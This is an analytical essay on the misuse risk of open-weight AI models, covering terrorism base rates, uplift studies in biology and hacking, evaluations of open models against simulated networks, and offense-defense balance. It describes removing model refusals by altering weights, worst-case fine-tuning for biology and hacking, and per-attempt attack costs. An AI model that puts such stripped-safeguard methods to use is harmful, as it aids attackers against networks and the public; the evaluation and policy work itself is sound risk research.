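In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds the same pattern in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events, where the median non-state attack killed no one. He adds that the list leaves out people the police caught before they released anything. He also notes that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale, and concludes that most bioterrorists are "very bad at their job".

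Zuckerberg's suggestion that there is little money in such attacks helps explain why organised crime has stayed away, but it doesn't explain much about the people who did try, since Aum wasn't motivated by money.

Another explanation is that killers have had easier methods. In 2016, a man with no training from any terrorist group shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading American biological weapons researcher, sent them. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, argue that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt.

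Would-be killers' choice of guns is reassuring about sophisticated weapons only while those weapons stay expensive and unreliable. If the killers chose guns because guns worked better, a model that made a virus cheap and dependable would remove that reason.

### People who want everyone to die

Most terrorists don't want to kill as many people as possible. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, lists publicity, legitimacy, intimidation, recruitment and polarization among the goals of terrorist organizations. A plague that killed their own supporters would be unlikely to help them recruit.

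*Who Would Destroy the World?* (Torres, 2018) collects examples of people and groups who wished for the end of humanity or of civilization, including believers who think they must help bring about the apocalypse, radical environmentalists who see people as a disease of the planet, and individuals with a private hatred of everyone. One of the two students who carried out the Columbine school massacre in 1999 had written that he wanted to kill all of mankind, but he attacked one school, with guns and home-made bombs that mostly failed.

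These cases prove that some people wish for human extinction, but not how common the wish is. Torres could find only people who had written the wish down or acted on it, and writing it down takes no commitment. Nobody knows how many of these people would have gone through with it.

People could also cause a catastrophe without wanting to. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) consider terrorists who might endanger humanity indirectly, for instance by sabotaging a defence against another disaster or setting off a much wider crisis. A group with ordinary political aims could do either. A count of people who want to kill everyone would therefore leave out some who might do so.

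The number of people who would try to cause mass harm is also not fixed. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković criticizes Bostrom for saying little about who belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use a weapon capable of mass harm whatever happened to them as a result. Ćirković thinks totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is poor evidence, and Ćirković doesn't estimate how many people are radicalized this way. But if he is right, the intense surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy could create more of the people it is meant to catch.

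New causes can also add to the number of people who would try to cause mass harm. There has already been some anti-AI violence, so *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines whether fear of AI might become such a cause.

### What people say in surveys

Surveys seem to show that destructive wishes are common. The political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux measured a "need for chaos" by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that society should be burned to the ground. In an early version of the work, from 2018, about 24% of the Americans surveyed agreed that it should. In a later study of four English-speaking countries, Arceneaux and colleagues (2021) found that some people with this need want to tear society down to rebuild it, while others seem to enjoy destruction for its own sake.

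A quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people, and almost none of them have committed arson. Agreeing with a survey statement is anonymous and takes little effort, and "burned to the ground" can mean anything from arson to voting for an outsider. The researchers were mainly trying to explain why people share hostile political rumours, an act far less serious than murder.

Careless answers inflate survey estimates of support for violence. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) found that inattentive respondents often picked violent answers at random, and that vague questions made this worse. The median of earlier estimates of support for partisan violence was 18.5%, but it fell to 2.9% with clearer questions and attentive respondents.

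A survey is very unlikely to find people who would try to cause mass harm. If one person in a million would really kill a city's population, a survey of 5,000 people would have about a 0.5% chance of including at least one of them, and that person might lie. Surveys can measure how many people feel some of the resentment that might lead a few to attack, but an estimate of attackers based on that number would depend almost entirely on a guess about how many would act.

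### What 50 quiet years can show

No private group has killed thousands of people with a biological or chemical weapon in the last 50 years. It is tempting to conclude that the risk is close to zero, but a short calculation shows how little this record rules out. If the chance of such an attack is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of 50 years without one is

(1 − *p*)^50

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.06. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out a yearly risk above about 6%, but nothing lower. A yearly risk of 6% would mean a 46% chance of at least one such attack in the next ten years.

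Yearly rates much lower than 6% fit the record better, so 6% shouldn't be taken as an estimate. The chance of fifty quiet years would be 61% if the yearly risk were 1%, and 95% if it were 0.1%. The three rates have very different implications for policy, and we can't tell from the record which of the lower two is right.

The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dark Speculation* of the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They want analysts to work out systematically what kinds of catastrophe are possible before assigning probabilities to them. That seems right for AI, because for almost all of the past 50 years no widely available model could give an attacker useful help. The historical record therefore leaves out people who wanted to cause mass harm and lacked only the means.

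The absence of a catastrophe is stronger evidence about the people who did have the means. In one of Sotos's examples, 30,000 molecular biologists are able to cause a catastrophe. If that many have been able to for 20 years, they have had 600,000 person-years of opportunity without causing one, and the same method gives an upper limit of about one in 200,000 per person per year. Sotos's own guess of one in a million is well within that limit, and at that rate there would have been a 55% chance of no catastrophe in those 20 years. If only 300 people had the ability, the limit would rise to one in 2,000, which rules out very little.

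Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual is harder to reconcile with the record of attempts. If 8,000 people worldwide (one in a million) each made one biological attack during 50 years of adult life, there would be 160 attacks a year. The Global Terrorism Database records one every 18 months. Either there are far fewer such people than Bostrom thinks, which would support the advocates, or nearly all of them have never tried because it is too hard, which is what the advocates' critics fear.

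### Whether the people with the wish lack the skill

Many people suspect that the wish to cause mass death and the skill to do it rarely occur together. Becoming a virologist takes years of patient study, which somebody consumed by hatred may find hard to complete. Most people who do complete it have a career they don't want to lose and colleagues who would notice something odd.

The evidence for this is mixed. Aum had no trouble recruiting scientists, and Ivins was an expert with access to highly secure laboratories. In *Engineers of Jihad*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineering was by far the most popular subject among the militants who had been to university. That suggests technical education doesn't put people off violence, although engineers don't necessarily have the skills to grow a virus.

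A negative correlation isn't needed to explain the record, however. Suppose that one person in a million wants mass death, and that the wish is as common among the 30,000 skilled biologists as among everyone else. The expected number of people with both the wish and the skill is then 0.03, so there would probably be nobody, simply because both are rare. If the wish were ten times rarer among biologists, the expected number would be 0.003, which is hardly different in practice.

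Now suppose that a model gave the same skill to 100 million users. If one in a million of them wished to cause mass harm, the expected number with both the skill and the wish would be 100. The rarity of the skill and any tendency for skilled people to be peaceful would no longer protect anyone, so Premise 3 would depend only on how rare the wish is. One in a million is only Bostrom's guess. At one in a billion, the expected number would be 0.1, and the advocates would have a strong case.

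### Whether easier attacks would mean more of them

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each success. They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise the first two. A plotter used to have to either ask other people for advice, and risk meeting an informer, or work alone. An AI model can give advice that adapts to the plotter's problems without anyone else learning of the plan, especially if it is an unrestricted model on a private computer, where no company can see the conversation.

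They warn that "likely" refers only to whether the number of attempts goes up, not to how much. They are only moderately confident, and expect physical obstacles to limit the severity of attacks.

In one reported case, attacks with a new weapon multiplied very quickly. Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and more than 233 in the first half of 2023. The cartels already had enemies and were willing to kill them, so the drones may mostly have replaced other weapons. But if the new weapon were a contagious disease, using it in place of guns could raise the number of deaths enormously even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

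People who already want to commit violence have started using AI. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using it years earlier. They had used it to plan attacks and design explosives, but not for weapons of mass destruction. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb*, a review of terrorists' use of chatbots, opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with help from AI. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. These cases support that argument and suggest that most violent people still turn to familiar weapons. Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative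 rather than revolutionary".

Whether attempts increase matters a great deal to the optimists' argument. Alexander argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it 1,000 times as effective, so the world will see a small AI-assisted attack first and react. He acknowledges that the strongest counterargument is that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points. He thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier, and that AI-assisted hacking will alarm people in any case.

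At the Global Terrorism Database's rate of 33 attacks in 50 years, there is roughly a 52% chance that any given year will have none. If AI doubled the number of attempts, this would fall to about 27%. So if the gap between the two levels of effectiveness lasted a year, there would probably be an attempt in that time, but it would be unwise to count on it. An attempt might also provide little warning, because the median attack kills nobody and doubling its effectiveness would not change that.

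### How developers imagine the attacker

An estimate of how many people would try to cause mass harm is of little use without some idea of who they are. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that they describe attackers in very different ways. Amazon describes someone who is not an expert in the subject. Anthropic describes individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. For the most advanced weapons, it also includes well-resourced teams of experts. The coding company Magic describes a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, Nvidia and NAVER don't describe the attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published nothing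 comparable, although they can't withdraw a released model if they misjudge who might misuse it.

Zhang proposes that developers describe attackers by six attributes:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts for existing services | Makes breakthroughs in AI |
| Prior knowledge of the subject | None | Mastery |
| Organization | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more |
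| Infrastructure | Public resources | Large facilities of its own |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

With four levels for infrastructure and five for every other attribute, the scheme allows 12,500 kinds of attacker. It leaves out motive, which makes sense for testing models because a model helps a fanatic and an extortionist equally well if they have the same skills. But this means the scheme can describe what an attacker could do, but not how many attackers to expect.

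The scheme helps explain past cases such as Aum, which would rank near the top for organization, money and time but failed mostly because it lacked practical knowledge. Zhang cites research that identifies this kind of knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down, as a major constraint on weapons programmes.

Zhang treats the ability to remove a model's refusals by altering its weights as a sign of the second-highest level of technical sophistication. But people can now download models that someone else has altered, so a much less skilled attacker can have the same model. A developer who assumes that only experts will get around its safeguards is therefore planning for too few attackers.

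The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Harvard paper from October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to a major attack, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), published as *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper defined "major" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He predicted that the model behind a very large attack would probably be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

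That prediction is fairly safe, because it leaves out only closed models with good safeguards. Still, if it proved wrong, that would suggest that even good safeguards don't stop determined attackers. But a pre-mortem starts by assuming the disaster has happened, so it is better for finding weak points than for estimating how many people are looking for them.

The threshold is also much lower than the scale of the catastrophes that Bostrom and Sotos discuss. Aum's subway attack, which killed 13 people and seriously injured about 50, would just meet it. The first event of this size could therefore be only weak evidence about whether anyone will try to kill millions.

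### Crime for profit

By contrast, people will certainly try to steal. In 2024 the FBI received almost 860,000 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of more than $16 billion. Zuckerberg's point about money explains much of the difference from biological attacks. Fraud and ransomware make money, and a criminal who succeeds can repeat the crime the next day.

If Premise 3 means that few people have harmful aims, it is therefore false for crimes of this sort. Advocates of unrestricted models can still correctly reply that thieves are a small minority of users and that each does limited damage.

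The damage from cyberattacks is less reliably limited. In May 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide attacked the company that runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut the pipeline down for several days, and petrol stations across the Southeast ran dry. The gang then said, probably truthfully, that it had wanted to make money and not to cause problems for society. A gang with better tools and no more foresight could do far more damage to a power grid or a hospital network without meaning to, so it would not appear in any count of people who wanted to cause mass harm.

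## How much does an unrestricted model add to an attacker's ability?

An unrestricted model adds a lot to what an unskilled attacker can do to a computer network, because the strongest models can now carry out much of an attack themselves. It probably adds less in biology, where someone still has to obtain materials and work with them by hand. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the increase in a person's ability over what they could do without the model. In the formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe, uplift raises *c*, the chance that any one attacker succeeds.

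### What to compare a model with

How much a model adds to an attacker's ability depends on what the attacker would have used instead. Someone who could find the same instructions in a library gains no new ability from a model that provides them. Many assessments of new models therefore try to estimate only the added, or marginal, risk. Zhang takes this concept from Kapoor and colleagues (2024).

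How much a new model appears to add can depend heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker's chance of success is 1 in 10,000 with a search engine, 4 in 10,000 with the best existing open-weight model and 5 in 10,000 with a new one. The new model adds four chances in 10,000 compared with the search engine, but only one compared with the older model. If the attacker could also reach 5 in 10,000 by tricking a company's hosted model into helping, the new model adds nothing. Zhang warns that estimates of marginal risk can mislead because it is often hard to establish a shared baseline.

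A developer deciding whether to publish another model can reasonably compare it with the models people already have. But this comparison can't show whether the world is better off with unrestricted models, because it leaves out the effects of the earlier ones. It also allows risk to build up unnoticed. If each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 10%, no single release looks important, but together they multiply that chance by about 2.6.

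### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests, but that tells us little when anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals, then trained one copy further on biology and another on hacking, and compared these with other open and closed models. They assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

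Removing the refusals was easy and did not make gpt-oss noticeably less capable. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology copy did better than human experts. The copy was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On four outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open model R1. On most of OpenAI's tests, another model that people could already download did about as well as the original gpt-oss.

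The extra training in hacking achieved very little. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, rather than a lack of security knowledge.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that even the specially trained copies stayed below the "High" threshold in both biology and hacking, and the company released the model.

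OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its method was better than the usual one because it tested something close to what a capable attacker would use. The comparison with other open models was uneven because none of them received the extra training. Those models were therefore more dangerous than they looked, and the release probably added even less to existing risk than the scores suggest.

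Wallace and colleagues warn that if developers rely on marginal risk alone, a series of releases could bring open models to high or critical levels without any single large step. They advise developers to consider absolute risk too. They also thought that even small open models might eventually cross OpenAI's threshold. The hacking results, at least, are now out of date.

### Novices answering biology questions

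To measure how much a person gains from using a model, researchers give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare how they do. Testing the model alone can't show this gain.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much models helped 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months, alternately with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long computing task. The longest tasks had a 13-hour limit. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025.

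Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is a gain of about three and a half times; the paper's headline figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts who had only the internet scored 22.2%. On a test about working with dangerous pathogens, the novices improved from 10.4% to 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these comparisons may overstate how well the novices did against them. On a test of molecular biology, the experts scored higher even when the novices had models, 32.5% to 25.3%.

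Novices did not benefit from using models on one long task, which involved designing a virology experiment. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone doing that task had received the scientific paper containing the key method, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left the models with much less to add. If they are right, a good part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right information quickly.

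Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one set of practical biology questions, the models scored 60.5% and the novices with models scored 42.2%. The novices did not always know when to trust an answer or what to ask next. An attacker can learn to use a model better, so the uplift measured in this study isn't an upper limit, even for the same models.

About 90% of the study's participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, even though they were using ordinary hosted models. If that is typical, an unrestricted model would have offered them little extra on questions like these in 2025. But most of the questions were ones a legitimate scientist might ask, so they are a weak test of how a hosted model would treat somebody openly planning an attack.

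### Novices in a laboratory

Answering a question about a virus is much easier than growing one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience in a laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five exercises that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models of the time. The companies' safety filters were switched off for the trial, so these models were closer to unrestricted ones than the public versions were.

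Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

Models seemed to help with parts of the work. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of those without. Those with models finished this task about six days sooner, and they got further in nearly every stage the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model made success in a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

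That range includes both no effect and a doubling. The trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true doubling in the odds of completing the three central tasks, because so few people in either group finished them. It therefore doesn't show that AI is no help to novices in the laboratory. It is better evidence against very large effects, such as a tenfold gain on a typical task, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

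Small gains could multiply over several steps. If three necessary tasks were independent and each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The trial found no clear sign of this. Its estimate for the three central tasks together was 1.3 times, again with a wide range.

The participants' difficulties suggest what still limits an attacker. Models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and novices had no good way to notice these errors. Participants who used the models more did no better in the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph.

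Hong and colleagues removed obstacles that real attackers would face. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, and never had to combine the separate exercises into one project. An attacker who overcame these obstacles would have made a virus, but would still have to harm people with it. A novice's chance of carrying out a biological attack is therefore far lower than the 5% success rate in the trial.

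But models have improved since the summer of 2025, and better models should make some of these mistakes less often, especially the wrong sequences. The results also apply only to novices, because neither experiment included people with scientific training. Hong and colleagues point out that trained scientists can recognise a bad answer and ask sharper questions, so a model might help them more. A disaffected graduate student may therefore gain more from an unrestricted model than a novice would.

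### What open-weight models now know about biology

The models that anyone can download today are better than those used in both experiments. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an open-weight Chinese model released in June. It found the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model released about four months after the laboratory trial ended.

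On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, and Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest closed models at the time, scored 92.9%. The small gap mainly shows that the test is now too easy to separate them. It also suggests that a lack of textbook knowledge no longer limits people who use open models.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models that CAISI tested. CAISI didn't measure whether the answers were right, so the result describes the model's safeguards and doesn't show how much it would help an attacker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks, and that it refused none of the tasks.

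In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company's extensive tests could no longer show that the model was unable to do so, which does not mean that it was able to. If SaferAI is right, open models are probably already at or near that level.

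### Open models against simulated networks

In hacking, an attacker can give a model access to a computer and let it write the commands, read the results and decide what to do next. The user's lack of skill therefore matters much less than in laboratory work, and testing the model alone is a fairly direct test of what the user can do with it.

One such test is The Last Ones, a simulated company network built for AISI. It has about 20 machines, and a full attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had completed it in one of ten attempts. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average,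 compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, the network's designers had planted a route for an attacker to find, and the model started from inside. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in.

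Kimi K3 did much worse on harder technical work. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it turned none into full control of the program, while the best closed models did so for about 20. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found similarly uneven results. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. But it completed none of the tasks that required finding new weaknesses in real products.

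Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of this gap within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the open model matched Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. These networks had live antivirus software and patched machines, and Kimi K3.1 Pro got around the defences in some runs, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Claude Mythos 5 finished two.

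Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the results support no claim stronger than "comparable". It is clearer that the open model's ability is well above zero, which was not true of any open model on The Last Ones at the start of the year.

Without modification, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so in hacking there is now very little difference between an open-weight model and an unrestricted one. Removing refusals matters more in biology, where GLM-5.2 still refused some requests.

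These tests leave out some of an attacker's work, because government specialists set up the models, supplied the computing and described the task. A novice would have to do all three, and the best open models don't run on a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each. An attacker would probably have to rent powerful servers or find someone who offered the model as a service. The thousands of altered models that people can run at home are mostly much smaller, and these results don't apply to them.

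Price is less of an obstacle. In July, AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they roughly matched.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models in late 2026 are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. AISI gave that range in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and judged in December that the gap had broadly held. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open model on its index at the upper end of the range.

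| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Similar closed model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
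| GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | Not named | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Attacks on better-defended networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months | AISI |

All but one of these estimates concern hacking, and AISI cautions against applying its own to other fields. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

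Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, what people can do with them can change a lot. In July, AISI could not tell whether open models would match the jump in ability that two closed models had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it before the end of the year. When closed models improve quickly, open models that stay five months behind improve just as quickly, and so do the abilities of anyone who downloads them.

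Closed models have also improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run when their safeguards against hacking were off. If the lag between closed and open models stays the same, an open model should be able to do this in the first half of 2027.

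How much risk an open release adds depends on how well the safeguards on closed models worked before it. If they worked perfectly, attackers got no help from the newest closed models, and the open release a few months later gives them the whole improvement at once. If the safeguards were easy to get around, attackers already have the ability, and the open model mainly gives them privacy and a lower price. Real safeguards presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and may well work differently for hacking and biology.

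### The chance of success per attempt

For one narrow kind of cyberattack, the increase in an attacker's ability is large and fairly well measured. At the start of 2026, someone with no hacking skill who already had a way into a small, badly defended company network and left the rest to an open-weight model had close to no chance of taking over the whole network. By late July, the chance was about one in ten. It is probably higher now, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has beaten better defences.

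An attacker can rerun a model that succeeds only one time in ten. If the attempts were independent, 22 of them would give a 90% chance of at least one success, and at GLM-5.2's price of $46 each they would cost about $1,000. Repeated attempts would rarely work against a single well-run company, because somebody should notice the failures. Wallace and colleagues made the same point about attackers who want to stay hidden on live systems. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they hit can try 22 different ones.

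A skilled criminal could already do all this, so the model saves them perhaps 20 hours of work per target rather than giving them a new ability. It adds much more to an unskilled attacker's ability. But taking over a small company's network is far from a catastrophe, and none of these tests can measure the chance of shutting down a country's power grid. Better scores on harder networks make it likely that this chance has risen too, but we can only guess by how much.

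We don't know how likely a novice's biological attack would be to succeed without a model, or how much a current model would multiply that chance. Suppose ten people try without a model, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.01%. If a model multiplied each person's chance by 2.6, the top of the range in the laboratory trial, the overall chance would rise to about 0.026%. A multiplier of 100 would raise it to about 1%.

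The trial makes a multiplier of 100 look very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, although it tested separate exercises rather than an attack. It is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models or people with some training. On paper tasks, which don't depend on manual skill or materials, 2025 models already more than tripled novices' performance.

The chance that a novice's biological attack would succeed has therefore probably risen from a very low level, but by less than the chance of a successful intrusion into a small network. The evidence above is consistent with anything from almost no increase since early 2025 to a severalfold one. The range is even wider for trained people, because neither experiment tested them.

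## When does giving everyone the same model favour defenders?

Giving everyone the same model favours defenders when they can find nearly all their weak points and fix them before an attack. When defenders can find only some of them, the model may help attackers more. Premise 4, that threatened people can defend themselves with the same tools, therefore depends on how good the tools are and what defenders do with them. Researchers study this question as the offense-defense balance, which is how easy attacks are to carry out compared with how easy they are to prevent or withstand.

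### Why attackers gain first

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio of attack spending to defence spending needed for an attack to succeed often changes as both sides spend more. Many writers on war had treated this ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, $6 million should just beat $2 million. In the paper's models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

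Their cyber model concerns zero-days, software flaws that the people responsible for the software don't know about. An attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds, and more searching by both sides gives it more to use. But a system has a limited number of flaws, and a defender who searches hard enough will find almost all of them. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten.

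An attacker may need only one flaw, so it is useful to calculate the chance of having at least one. Suppose that each side independently finds each of the ten flaws with probability *p*. The chance that the attacker has found a particular flaw and the defender has missed it is *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that this is true of at least one flaw is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10

| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Chance that the attacker has a flaw the defender missed |
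|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.95 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 9% |

A model that raised *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 for both attackers and defenders would make this system much less safe. It would be as safe as before only once both sides could find nine flaws out of ten.

The same formula also covers cases where only one side has the model. If the model raises a user's chance of finding each flaw from 0.1 to 0.5, the attacker has a usable flaw 40% of the time when only the defender has the model, and 99.7% of the time when only the attacker does. The technology companies that signed July's open letter are therefore right that defenders need good models once attackers have them. But in this example, giving the defender the model too only lowers the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw from 99.7% to 94%, which is still higher than when neither side has the model.

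A better argument for advocates is that everyone would be using the *same* model. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that two sides using automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people searching in their own ways, which would favour the defender. Suppose each side finds half the flaws, but the defender finds 90% of those the attacker finds. The attacker's chance of having a usable flaw then falls from 94% to 40%. The defender is better off than before the model existed if the overlap is above about 82%. Nobody can assume that much overlap, because an attacker can train the model further, combine it with other tools or search for longer.

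Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching for software flaws ambiguous. In the long run, they think it would clearly favour defenders if the tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

### Defences that never cover everything

The invasion model works similarly. An army attacks a front with ten possible crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops. To break through at a point, it needs twice the defender's strength there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it has to spread its army evenly, while the attacker can concentrate. If each side has one unit, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through, and with five or more none do, because the defender is strong enough at every point.

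Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be safe. A defender who invests enough must be able to defend every point fully. Until the defender has invested that much, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Finally, an attack must be able to do damage through a single gap, but do almost none if there are no gaps.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each of ten incoming missiles and 80% of them hit, two missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through. A ship can't build a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Even if more powerful AI eventually favours defenders in one field, it may not in others.

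### What defenders need besides the model

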